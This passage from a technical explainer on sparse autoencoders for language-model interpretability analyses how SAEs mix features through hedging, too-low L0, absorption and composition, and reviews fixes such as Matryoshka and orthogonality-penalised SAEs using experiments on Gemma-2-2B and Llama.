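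Regression has a close counterpart, called omitted-variable bias. If a model leaves out a relevant variable, the coefficients of correlated variables take on part of its effect. To see the parallel, suppose that the latent fires exactly when feature 1 is present and that the decoder also has a bias. Least squares then gives the decoder direction

$$a_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\,a_2$$

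where $P(2 \mid 1)$ is the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present. The bracket has the same sign as the correlation and is zero for independent features. The bias takes care of the part of feature 2 that doesn't depend on feature 1.

Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on four versions of such data, and the signs came out as the formula predicts.

| Relation between the features | $P(2 \mid 1)$ | $P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)$ | Bracket | What the trained latent contained |
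|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Feature 2 implies feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | The same, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Feature 1 *minus* some of feature 2 |

In the independent case, the decoder bias contained 0.2 units of feature 2, as it should according to the formula.

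The L1 penalty prevented mixing only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, feature 2 sometimes appears alone, and a latent whose encoder contains some of feature 2 fires on those inputs too, which increases the penalty. The mixing remained at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but disappeared at 0.1. When feature 2 implies feature 1, feature 2 never appears alone, so mixing causes no extra firing. When the correlation is negative, the latent contains a negative amount of feature 2, which can only make it fire less. A stronger penalty didn't help in either of these last two cases.

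As a control, Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent. The SAE then recovered both features whether the correlation was positive or negative, even with the weak penalty. So correlation causes hedging only when the SAE lacks a latent for one of the features.

### Hedging in Gemma-2-2B

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so hedging there has to be measured indirectly. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the existing latent.

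Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million. For each old latent, they measured how much of the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions lay in the span of the 64 new decoder directions. They then subtracted the amount that lay in the span of 64 random directions. The average over the old latents is the "hedging degree", and anything above zero counts as hedging. They used the decoder because absorption, described below, changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

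Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents tested in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than in wider SAEs, but it never reached zero. Layer and L0 mattered much less than width. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, possibly because an L1 penalty discourages mixtures of positively correlated features, as in the one-latent experiment.

One example came from adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on CSS style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use when linking to style sheets and other files. The toy model predicts hedging for this sort of general-and-specific pair.

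The trend with width is more convincing than the claim that hedging never reaches zero. The random directions are a weak baseline, because language-model activations don't vary equally in all directions. Changes to a trained decoder and the new latents are both likely to lie mostly in the directions where activations vary most. The two would then overlap more than the random baseline even without hedging. The measure also depends on how many latents are added, and it kept rising up to about 250 latents.

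### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if it isn't allowed to use enough latents at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly.

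They then lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, to rule out that the SAE had merely failed to find it. The SAE moved away from that solution during training. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no components of each other. When the correlations were −0.4, the components were negative, and with no correlation there was no mixing. The mixing grew as the L0 fell further below 2, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features.

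An SAE with two latents, only one of which may be active per input, shows why this lowers the loss. Suppose feature 1 is present alone on 40% of inputs, both features are present on another 40%, and each has strength 1 when present. If the latents point along the true feature directions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, the SAE has to leave out one feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that tilting the first latent to $0.6a_1 + 0.4a_2$, rescaled to length 1, lowers the error to 0.154. Keeping the first latent at $a_1$ and pointing the second along $a_1 + a_2$ instead lowers it to zero. Each kind of input then has its own latent, but no latent represents feature 2 by itself.

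They also prove that if some inputs have more than $k$ active features, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of a TopK SAE's squared error, so gradient descent will leave it. However, the proof assumes an SAE without biases. In that model, any two features that ever occur together create a pull towards a *positive* mixture, even if they are independent or negatively correlated. In the trained SAEs, uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The decoder bias probably explains the discrepancy. As in the one-latent case, it can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents only have to account for departures from the average.

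A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the true features. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, yet the SAE reconstructed the data better than an SAE with the true dictionary and the same L0, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88.

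This is a problem for the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which plots reconstruction error against L0 and favours the design with the lower curve. A design that found exactly the right features would lose this comparison at any L0 below the true value.

The starting L0 also mattered. The SAE learned the correct features when the L0 started at 20 and fell gradually to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when it started at 2 and rose to 11. It is therefore better to start too high than too low when adjusting the L0 during training.

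A wider SAE also needs a higher L0. With only 25 latents for the same 50 features, the cleanest SAEs had an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. Even in these SAEs, latents contained some of the features that had no latent of their own, as expected from the hedging experiments.

### How to tell that L0 is too low

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that uses only the decoder: the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. If two latents contain components $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the same extra feature, and their own features are orthogonal, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. If twenty latents each contain a component of 0.3, every pair of them has a similarity of 0.09, whereas the correct latents would have a similarity of zero. In the 50-feature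 data, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the features shared 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped slightly.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. In both models, the average similarity was high at low L0, fell steeply and levelled off at an L0 of about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that limit a simple classifier to a few latents. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. If the estimate is right, many of the latents researchers have been inspecting are mixtures of features.

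Mixed latents would be a particular problem for interventions. Strengthening one strengthens several features at once, perhaps in a combination that never otherwise occurs in the language model. Negative components may be even worse. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", and there is no reason to think that the reverse of a feature's direction means anything.

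In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the diagnostic's curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so they recommend it for ruling out values that are clearly too low, not for finding an exact optimum. The diagnostic also tracked classification performance less well at high L0. They tested only a few layers and assumed that all features are linear directions. Another limitation is that the diagnostic treats similarity between latents as a sign of error. If a language model represents related concepts with overlapping directions, the latents in the correct dictionary are also somewhat similar, and a different dictionary may have less similarity.

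There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, most decoder directions in a BatchTopK SAE had smaller projections onto typical activations than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but a new group of very large projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better at a high L0. In the toy data, their L0 also stayed near the correct value over a wide range of penalty strengths.

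### When one feature implies another

An SAE can mix features because doing so lowers its training loss, even when it has enough latents and can activate enough of them at once. The clearest case is when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal".

When an input has both features at strength 1, separate latents for $a_1$ and $a_2$ each have the value 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A single latent along $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the input just as well with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only 1.41. The L0 falls from 2 to 1. The SAE still needs a latent for animals that aren't dogs, but not one for "dog" alone, because that never occurs. Two latents are therefore enough for every input. One has the direction "animal" and is inactive on dogs, and the other has the direction "dog plus animal".

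Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. The "animal" latent looks correct in every example that activates it, but it fails to activate wherever a more specific latent has absorbed its direction.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Suppose the "dog" latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the "animal" direction. To keep the reconstruction perfect, the "animal" latent's value on dogs drops to $1 - \delta$, and the total L1 penalty on those inputs is

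$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

The penalty is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. It decreases steadily as $\delta$ rises, so gradient descent has no point partway at which to stop. Chanin and colleagues prove the same for decoder columns of any length, where the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

An L1 penalty rules out the "dog minus animal" direction from the previous section, since the penalty with that direction would be 3.41 here. But the penalty is lower with a "dog plus animal" direction than with the true features.

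In their first test, Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on four orthogonal features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 appear only with feature 0, while keeping it present on 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing when feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two features. The independent features were unaffected. A BatchTopK SAE showed the same pattern on similar data with 12 features. This type of SAE has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but it limits the number of active latents, so absorption frees one to represent something else.

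Hedging and absorption therefore affect a latent's weights differently. Hedging mixes the missing feature into both the encoder and the decoder of a latent. In absorption, the general latent's decoder is correct, but its encoder has a negative component of the specific feature, so the latent doesn't fire when that feature is present.

Real features vary in strength, and one rarely strictly implies another. Absorption still occurs under both conditions, but in a weaker form. When the strength of feature 0 varied, its latent had a value of 0.22 on an input where both features had strength 1, and 0 when feature 0 fell to 0.75. In another test, feature 0 was absent in 5% of the cases where feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 0 then had a value of only 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1 when feature 0 was alone, so reading the latent's value as the feature's strength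 would underestimate it by a third.

### Words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, because the correct answers are known. A specific word always implies its first letter. They took hundreds of public SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, which Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma-2-2B, and compared their latents with a linear probe trained on labelled words.

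One SAE had a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on the word "short", but another latent, which fires on variants of "short", did. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

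The researchers confirmed with an intervention that the model relied on the small "starts with S" component of the "short" latent for spelling. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set the latents to zero one at a time. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter far more than removing any other. After they took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing that latent no longer had a significant effect.

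They then counted such cases. A word counted as absorbed if the probe recognized its first letter, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on two other models. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

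In the sparsest SAEs, first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. At high L0, they missed fewer of the right words but fired on more of the wrong ones.

These results also complicate the case for an L0 of about 200. The best single latents for first letters were in SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. When the researchers tried to change the model's answer by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's, an L0 of 75 to 150 worked best. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from such averages, because the lowest L0 worked best for rare letters like "z". The classifiers in the classification benchmark could also combine several latents, which can make up for gaps in any one of them. The best L0 may therefore depend on how common a concept is and on whether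 the user wants to read one latent or several.

### Splitting and composition

Absorption leaves a general latent with gaps, but sometimes the general latent disappears altogether, which Bricken and colleagues had called feature splitting. For example, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how a latent for punctuation may be replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If every punctuation mark has its own latent, which already contains the "punctuation" direction, a general latent has nothing left to reconstruct and would only add to the sparsity penalty. If some marks are too rare to have their own latents, the general latent remains but fires only on those.

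Splitting can be harmless. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". Both are easy to name, and a classifier that uses the two together recognizes the letter well. But if the language model uses the general concept, an SAE that has only the specific ones misrepresents the model's computation. The user also has to find every latent the concept was split into. In the first-letter tests, splitting was more common at lower L0. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that a split "a" latent was no longer split when they allowed more active latents.

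A sparse autoencoder with enough latents can lower its L1 penalty by mixing features even when neither feature implies the other. Suppose that an image contains one of three colours and one of three shapes, chosen independently. Six latents can describe every image with two active at a time, for an L1 penalty of 2. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, for a penalty of 1.41. A latent for a combination is called a composed feature, and the standard example is "red triangle". It is easy to name and may fire exactly when it should, so it can pass two of the tests for inspectability. But it hides the fact that colour and shape vary independently, and nobody could use it to change the colour without changing the shape.

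The four-latent SAE recovered independent features so well because it had only as many latents as features, which left none to represent combinations. An SAE with many more latents than features might have done worse on the same data.

Some evidence suggests that composition happens in language models. Researchers have trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It decomposed a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Bussmann and colleagues also cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts. The rest are sparser descriptions of concepts that the smaller SAE already covered.

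### Matryoshka SAEs

These failures share a cause: a specific latent can take over the work of a general one at no cost to the reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues remove this possibility by making the general latents reconstruct the input on their own. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has one ordered list of latents and several nested dictionaries, each made of the first $m$ latents for some $m$. Training minimizes the sum of their errors,

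$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only, plus a term that revives dead latents. The early latents contribute to every reconstruction, so broad, common features tend to end up there. Later latents can add detail, but they can't fill a gap that an early latent leaves in the smaller reconstructions.

In the "animal" and "dog" example, 10% of inputs contain both features. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "animal" latent. If a "dog" latent absorbs the "animal" direction, the "animal" latent does not fire on dogs, so the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing on those inputs and its average error is 0.20. If the "animal" latent fires on dogs, the average error is 0.10, so the new loss penalizes absorption.

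But the smallest dictionary is also a one-latent SAE, and the best direction for one latent was $a_1 + 0.3\,a_2$, with an error of 0.07. The term that prevents absorption therefore also rewards hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso make this criticism more generally, arguing that the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, which hedge the most.

Matryoshka SAEs still have good reported results. Bussmann and colleagues built artificial data from a tree of features in which a child never appears without its parent. A standard SAE's parent latents switched off whenever a child was present, but the Matryoshka SAE's stayed on, and its directions matched the true ones with only small errors. On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption than standard SAEs and less similarity between decoder directions, with slightly worse reconstruction. Its performance on practical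 tasks also often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs got worse. However, an absorption score counts failures to fire, so it wouldn't detect a latent that fires correctly but whose direction includes a small component of another feature.

Absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder and hedging adds a positive one, so the two might cancel. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tested this by weighting each nested dictionary's loss. In toy data with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0 on the inner dictionary produced absorption, and a very large weight produced hedging. With a weight of 0.25, the latents were almost exactly correct. Training started at the correct solution, so this shows that the SAE can stay there, but not that it would get there from a different starting point.

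The balance also depended on the symmetry. When the three children appeared with probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5 given the parent, no single weight worked for all of them. At 0.17, the best compromise, the parent latent still contained some of the most common child, and the rarest child's latent had absorbed some of the parent. Concepts in language differ in frequency at least this much, so a perfect balance seems to require a separate weight for each latent.

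An imperfect balance still helped on Gemma-2-2B. The researchers trained SAEs with five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and weighted each 0.75 times as heavily as the next larger one. These SAEs did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on classification with few latents, on feature splitting, and on a test of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. They also kept absorption low. But SAEs with heavier weights on the inner dictionaries did better on a test of removing a spurious concept. The researchers don't know why, since this test should measure nearly the same thing as the other removal test.

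Nesting doesn't guarantee stable features either. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the same useful latents may not reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

The table shows why no single setting removes all the mixtures. Adding latents reduces hedging, but it makes absorption more likely and raises the L0 that the SAE needs. Weakening the penalty helps against absorption and a low L0, but it can bring back hedging between positively correlated features.

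| Mechanism | Cause | Correlation needed | Effect of more latents | Effect of a stronger penalty or lower L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging (too few latents) | Squared error rewards partial reconstruction of a feature that has no latent | Any, positive or negative | Less mixing | Can prevent mixing if the correlation is positive and weak; no help if it is negative or one feature implies the other |
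| Too few active latents | Squared error rewards partial reconstruction of features whose latents can't fire | Any, positive or negative | A higher L0 becomes necessary | More mixing |
| Absorption and splitting | One latent costs less than two | One feature always or nearly always implies the other | More absorption and splitting | More absorption and splitting |
| Composition | One latent costs less than two | None, if the features sometimes occur together | More room for combinations | A greater saving from each combination |

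## Does it help to force features to be uncorrelated or orthogonal?

If correlation and overlap lead sparse methods to mix features, an obvious remedy is to penalize both during training. But keeping features separate can mean three different things. Two latents are uncorrelated if the value of one doesn't improve a linear prediction of the other. They are statistically independent if the value of one carries no information about the other. Their directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, regardless of how often the latents fire together. A representation can meet one of these conditions without meeting all three.

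### Uncorrelated latents can be the wrong ones

Suppose two features have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and each has strength 1 when present. Each fires on 20% of inputs, and they fire together on 10%. If they were independent, they would fire together on 4%. Their covariance is $0.10 - 0.04 = 0.06$ and each has variance $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so their correlation is $0.06/0.16 = 0.375$.

Principal component analysis always returns orthogonal directions with uncorrelated values. Here it returns the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, rescaled to length 1, so the new values are proportional to the sum and the difference of the two features.

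| Features present | Share of inputs | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only 1 | 10% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only 2 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 10% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The sum and difference of the two features have a correlation of exactly zero, but neither matches a feature. The sum is positive when either feature is present, and the difference is zero when both are. The sum and difference also aren't independent, because a difference of 1 always comes with a sum of 1. No two directions give independent values on these data.

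The true features are orthogonal but correlated, so a strict decorrelation penalty would rule them out. The L1 penalty is slightly lower for the true features than for the principal components, averaging 0.40 per input compared with 0.42. Adding a strong decorrelation penalty could therefore prevent a model from finding the true features when sparsity alone would find them.

Independent features can also appear correlated when their directions overlap. Suppose two features are independent and equally common, with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Measuring them with dot products gives $z_1 + 0.6z_2$ and $0.6z_1 + z_2$, which have a correlation of 0.88. This correlation comes entirely from the overlap between the directions, so it gives no information about which concepts occur together.

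### How networks arrange related features

Suppose a network measures each feature by taking a dot product with that feature's unit direction and applying a ReLU, and two features of strength 1 have directions with cosine similarity $c$. When only one feature is present, the reading for the other should be 0. It is 0 if $c$ is negative, because of the ReLU, but $c$ if $c$ is positive. When both are present, each reading is $1 + c$ instead of 1. Negative overlap therefore causes no error for features that never occur together, but the network measures features that often occur together more accurately when their directions are orthogonal.

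The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 tended to give correlated features orthogonal directions and anti-correlated features opposite ones. When the correlated features couldn't all be orthogonal, the networks placed them side by side.

Storing correlated features side by side is a sensible second choice to making them orthogonal, because the overlap between them can carry information. If two features always fire together, a network can store both along one direction, each with a squared length of 0.5. Each feature's output then receives 0.5 from the feature itself and 0.5 from its partner, which adds up to the correct value of 1. This uses one dimension instead of two, and half the total squared weight that orthogonal storage would need. The more reliably "December" and "Christmas" occur together, the closer they come to this case.

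Orthogonal features in the network don't guarantee a good dictionary, however. According to the theory in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), an optimal sparse code won't keep a parent feature and its child as separate latents, whatever the angle between them, unless they align perfectly. Absorption makes the pair stable because the two resulting latents never fire together. This fits the earlier toy experiments, where absorption appeared even though all the true directions were orthogonal. To prevent absorption, researchers have to change the SAE's training objective.

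Some features don't have a single direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced and equally common. The two coordinates are then uncorrelated for any pair of perpendicular axes, so every such pair satisfies both decorrelation and orthogonality, but none of the axes stands for a day. The coordinates are also far from independent, since together they must give a point on the circle. An SAE could instead use one latent per day, but neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62. A penalty on overlap would discourage this similarity, even though it reflects the order of the week.

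### Penalties on a network's own weights and activations

Researchers combined sparsity with orthogonality before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models. Xie, Zhang and Xing (2017), in *Learning Less-Overlapping Representations*, wanted each weight vector in a model to use its own small set of inputs. For example, each topic in a collection of documents should have its own characteristic words. For weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_m$ with dot products $G_{ij} = w_i^\top w_j$, their penalty is

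$$\text{tr}(G) - \log\det(G) + \gamma\sum_i \|w_i\|_1$$

The first two terms are smallest when the vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal. The last is an L1 penalty on the weights. Neither orthogonality nor sparsity alone keeps vectors from using the same inputs. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are orthogonal but use the same two inputs, and two sparse vectors can share the same few inputs. Vectors that are both sparse and orthogonal, such as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, usually use different inputs. Xie and colleagues report more interpretable weights and better performance on new data in document models, a language model and an image classifier. They leave a formal link between the penalty and the overlap for later work.

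This penalty doesn't work with superposition, because when there are more vectors than dimensions, the determinant of $G$ is zero and the penalty is infinite. Its interpretability also depends on the inputs already having names, as words do. The Independently Interpretable Lasso relied on the same assumption.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, applied a decorrelation penalty to the internal activations of language models. They added it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The penalty is

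$$\|zz^\top - I\|_F^2$$

where $z$ contains normalized activations, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the expression sums the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. They gave it a weight of 0.0001 and applied it in one layer of Llama 2 7B (base and chat versions) or Llama 3 8B Instruct. GPT-3.5 judged the responses on three data sets about toxicity, reframing negative thoughts and sycophancy.

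The decorrelation penalty improved on plain DPO in all nine combinations of model and data set. On toxicity, the share of acceptable responses rose from 44% to 56% for the Llama 2 base model and from 30% to 43% for the chat model, but only from 56% to 57% for Llama 3. An L1 penalty on the activations did worse than decorrelation in eight of the nine combinations. The results depended heavily on which layer received the decorrelation penalty.

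These results are about behaviour, and the case that the neurons became more readable is much weaker. Yan and colleagues measure decorrelation as one minus the cosine similarity between activations from *different inputs*. The penalty therefore pushes the activations for different texts apart and doesn't compare one neuron with another. Rotating the activation space would change what every neuron responds to without changing any of these cosines, so a network with one concept per neuron can receive the same score as one whose neurons each respond to many concepts.

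Yan and colleagues' argument connecting their measure to monosemantic neurons assumes a linear model and independent features, so it doesn't cover correlated features. They also found that activations varied more across dimensions in deeper layers after training with the penalty, and took this as a sign of sparsity. In the last layer of the toxicity model, the words most associated with the leading dimension included "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked", while those for early layers were mostly fragments. But this compares layers of models all trained with the penalty, so it can't show what the penalty changed.

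### Orthogonal sparse autoencoders

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalizes overlap between an SAE's decoder directions. Absorption and composition both create it. For example, a "dog" latent that has fully absorbed "animal" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "animal" latent. The latents for "red" and "red square" overlap in the same way.

At each training step, the method divides the latents at random into $K$ chunks $C_1, \dots, C_K$. Within its chunk, each latent pays for its closest neighbour:

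$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\, j \neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Comparing all pairs of the 65,536 latents at every step would be too slow, but any two latents eventually fall in the same random chunk.

A two-latent SAE with an L1 penalty shows what this can do. As before, "animal" occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with "dog" on another 10%. Let the "dog" latent absorb a fraction $\delta$ of the "animal" direction. With an L1 strength of 0.1 and a weight of 0.25 on the new term, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is

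$$0.01\Big[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\Big] + 0.25\,\frac{\delta^2}{1+\delta^2}$$

Without the second term, the loss keeps falling until $\delta = 1$. With it, the minimum is at about $\delta = 0.02$. A little absorption always remains because it lowers the rest of the loss linearly in $\delta$, while the second term grows quadratically. The irrelevant variable in the lasso example remained at every penalty strength for the same reason.

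Korznikov and colleagues built their method on BatchTopK and compared it with ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The table gives their results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 70 active latents per token on average. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE | Explained variance, Gemma | Absorption rate, Gemma | Explained variance, Llama | Absorption rate, Llama |
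|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.769 | 0.148 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.762 | 0.070 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.722 | 0.022 |

OrtSAE's orthogonality penalty cut absorption by more than half and only slightly worsened reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs cut absorption much further but worsened reconstruction more. In an earlier layer of Gemma-2-2B, one BatchTopK latent fired only on the word "Queen". Its direction was close to a combination of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general, so the general concept had its own latent again in OrtSAE.

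A different research group, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), got a similar result in *C2R*. They trained each kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B with five random seeds. The orthogonality penalty lowered the average absorption rate from 0.191 to 0.082 and hardly changed how well the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions. This is good evidence that the penalty reduces absorption, at least for the first letters of words, the test case used to measure it.

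Some of the other reported benefits are harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues measure composition by how similar each latent is to its nearest neighbour, and that score fell from 0.333 to 0.104. The penalty directly targets this similarity, so the drop only shows that training worked. Korznikov and colleagues use a meta-SAE, whose task also gets harder when the penalty pushes the decoder directions apart. Their claim of "9% more distinct features" means that 9% of OrtSAE latents have no close counterpart in the BatchTopK SAE, while 1.5% of BatchTopK latents have none in OrtSAE. A latent can lack a counterpart because it represents a feature that BatchTopK missed, or because the penalty moved its direction away from a feature.

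OrtSAE removed spurious correlations better than BatchTopK, scoring 0.322 versus 0.308 on Gemma and 0.151 versus 0.103 on Llama. It did about as well as the other designs on the accuracy of automatic explanations of its latents, on classification from a few latents, and on changing one attribute, such as a city's country, without changing others. If the penalty had separated many features that BatchTopK mixes together, one would expect the largest gain on the last test.

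Overlap matters most for interventions, and Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, work out how. Adding $\delta$ units of feature $j$ to an activation disturbs the dot-product readings of the other features by a total squared amount of

$$\delta^2\sum_{k \ne j}(d_k \cdot d_j)^2$$

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents under a penalty on all these squared overlaps, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and then fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems. The directions did not become more orthogonal without the penalty, and adding it left accuracy on a school mathematics test about the same. When they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still gave the correct answer, 624. They report that interventions on 12 latents for first names were more isolated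 with a stronger penalty.

The interference can't disappear, because this SAE has about 28 times as many latents as the model has dimensions. By the averaged form of the Welch bound, a one-unit intervention on the average latent produces squared overlaps with the other latents that sum to at least 27. Training can only spread this interference thinly, down to an overlap of about 0.02 with each other latent, which a small threshold can remove. More importantly, the language model also adapted to the new dictionary, so the experiment isn't evidence that the original network had nearly orthogonal features. It does suggest that a network can work well with such features, which is useful for building controllable models.

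### Every design assumes a geometry

An SAE already involves assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and an orthogonality penalty adds another. Hindupur and colleagues derive these assumptions from the region of activation space in which each latent fires. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. In a TopK SAE, a latent fires only if its activation is among the $k$ largest, so its region has a more complicated shape that depends mainly on angle. Fixing $k$ also amounts to assuming that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

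These predictions were tested on clusters of points, one cluster per concept. In the first test, some clusters in a plane lay closer to the origin than others, so no straight line could separate them from the rest. For a cluster that a line could separate, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1. For one that no line could separate, their scores never exceeded 0.5. TopK did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster.

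The second test used five clusters in 128-dimensional space, with the clusters varying along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, so any single $k$ was too small for some clusters or larger than others needed. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters, but when these SAEs weren't very sparse, the same latents often fired for different clusters.

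Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE for such data. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and its value depends on how close the input is to that point rather than on a dot product. The values of all latents must be non-negative and add up to 1, which sets most of them to zero but lets the number of active ones vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test. On activations from the image model DINOv2, some of its latents picked out classes perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps.

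These experiments show convincingly that different SAEs can miss different concepts in the same activations. They are weaker evidence about concepts that occur together, because Hindupur and colleagues used only mutually exclusive ones. A cluster is also different from a feature in the standard weighted sum. If two clusters lie in the same direction from the origin, a ReLU latent that fires on the nearer one also fires on the farther one. That is an error if they are separate concepts, but correct if they are weak and strong versions of the same concept. SpaDE's values add up to 1, so a second concept in an input can gain weight only if the first loses some. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting the design to the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

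### Duplicated latents and real overlap

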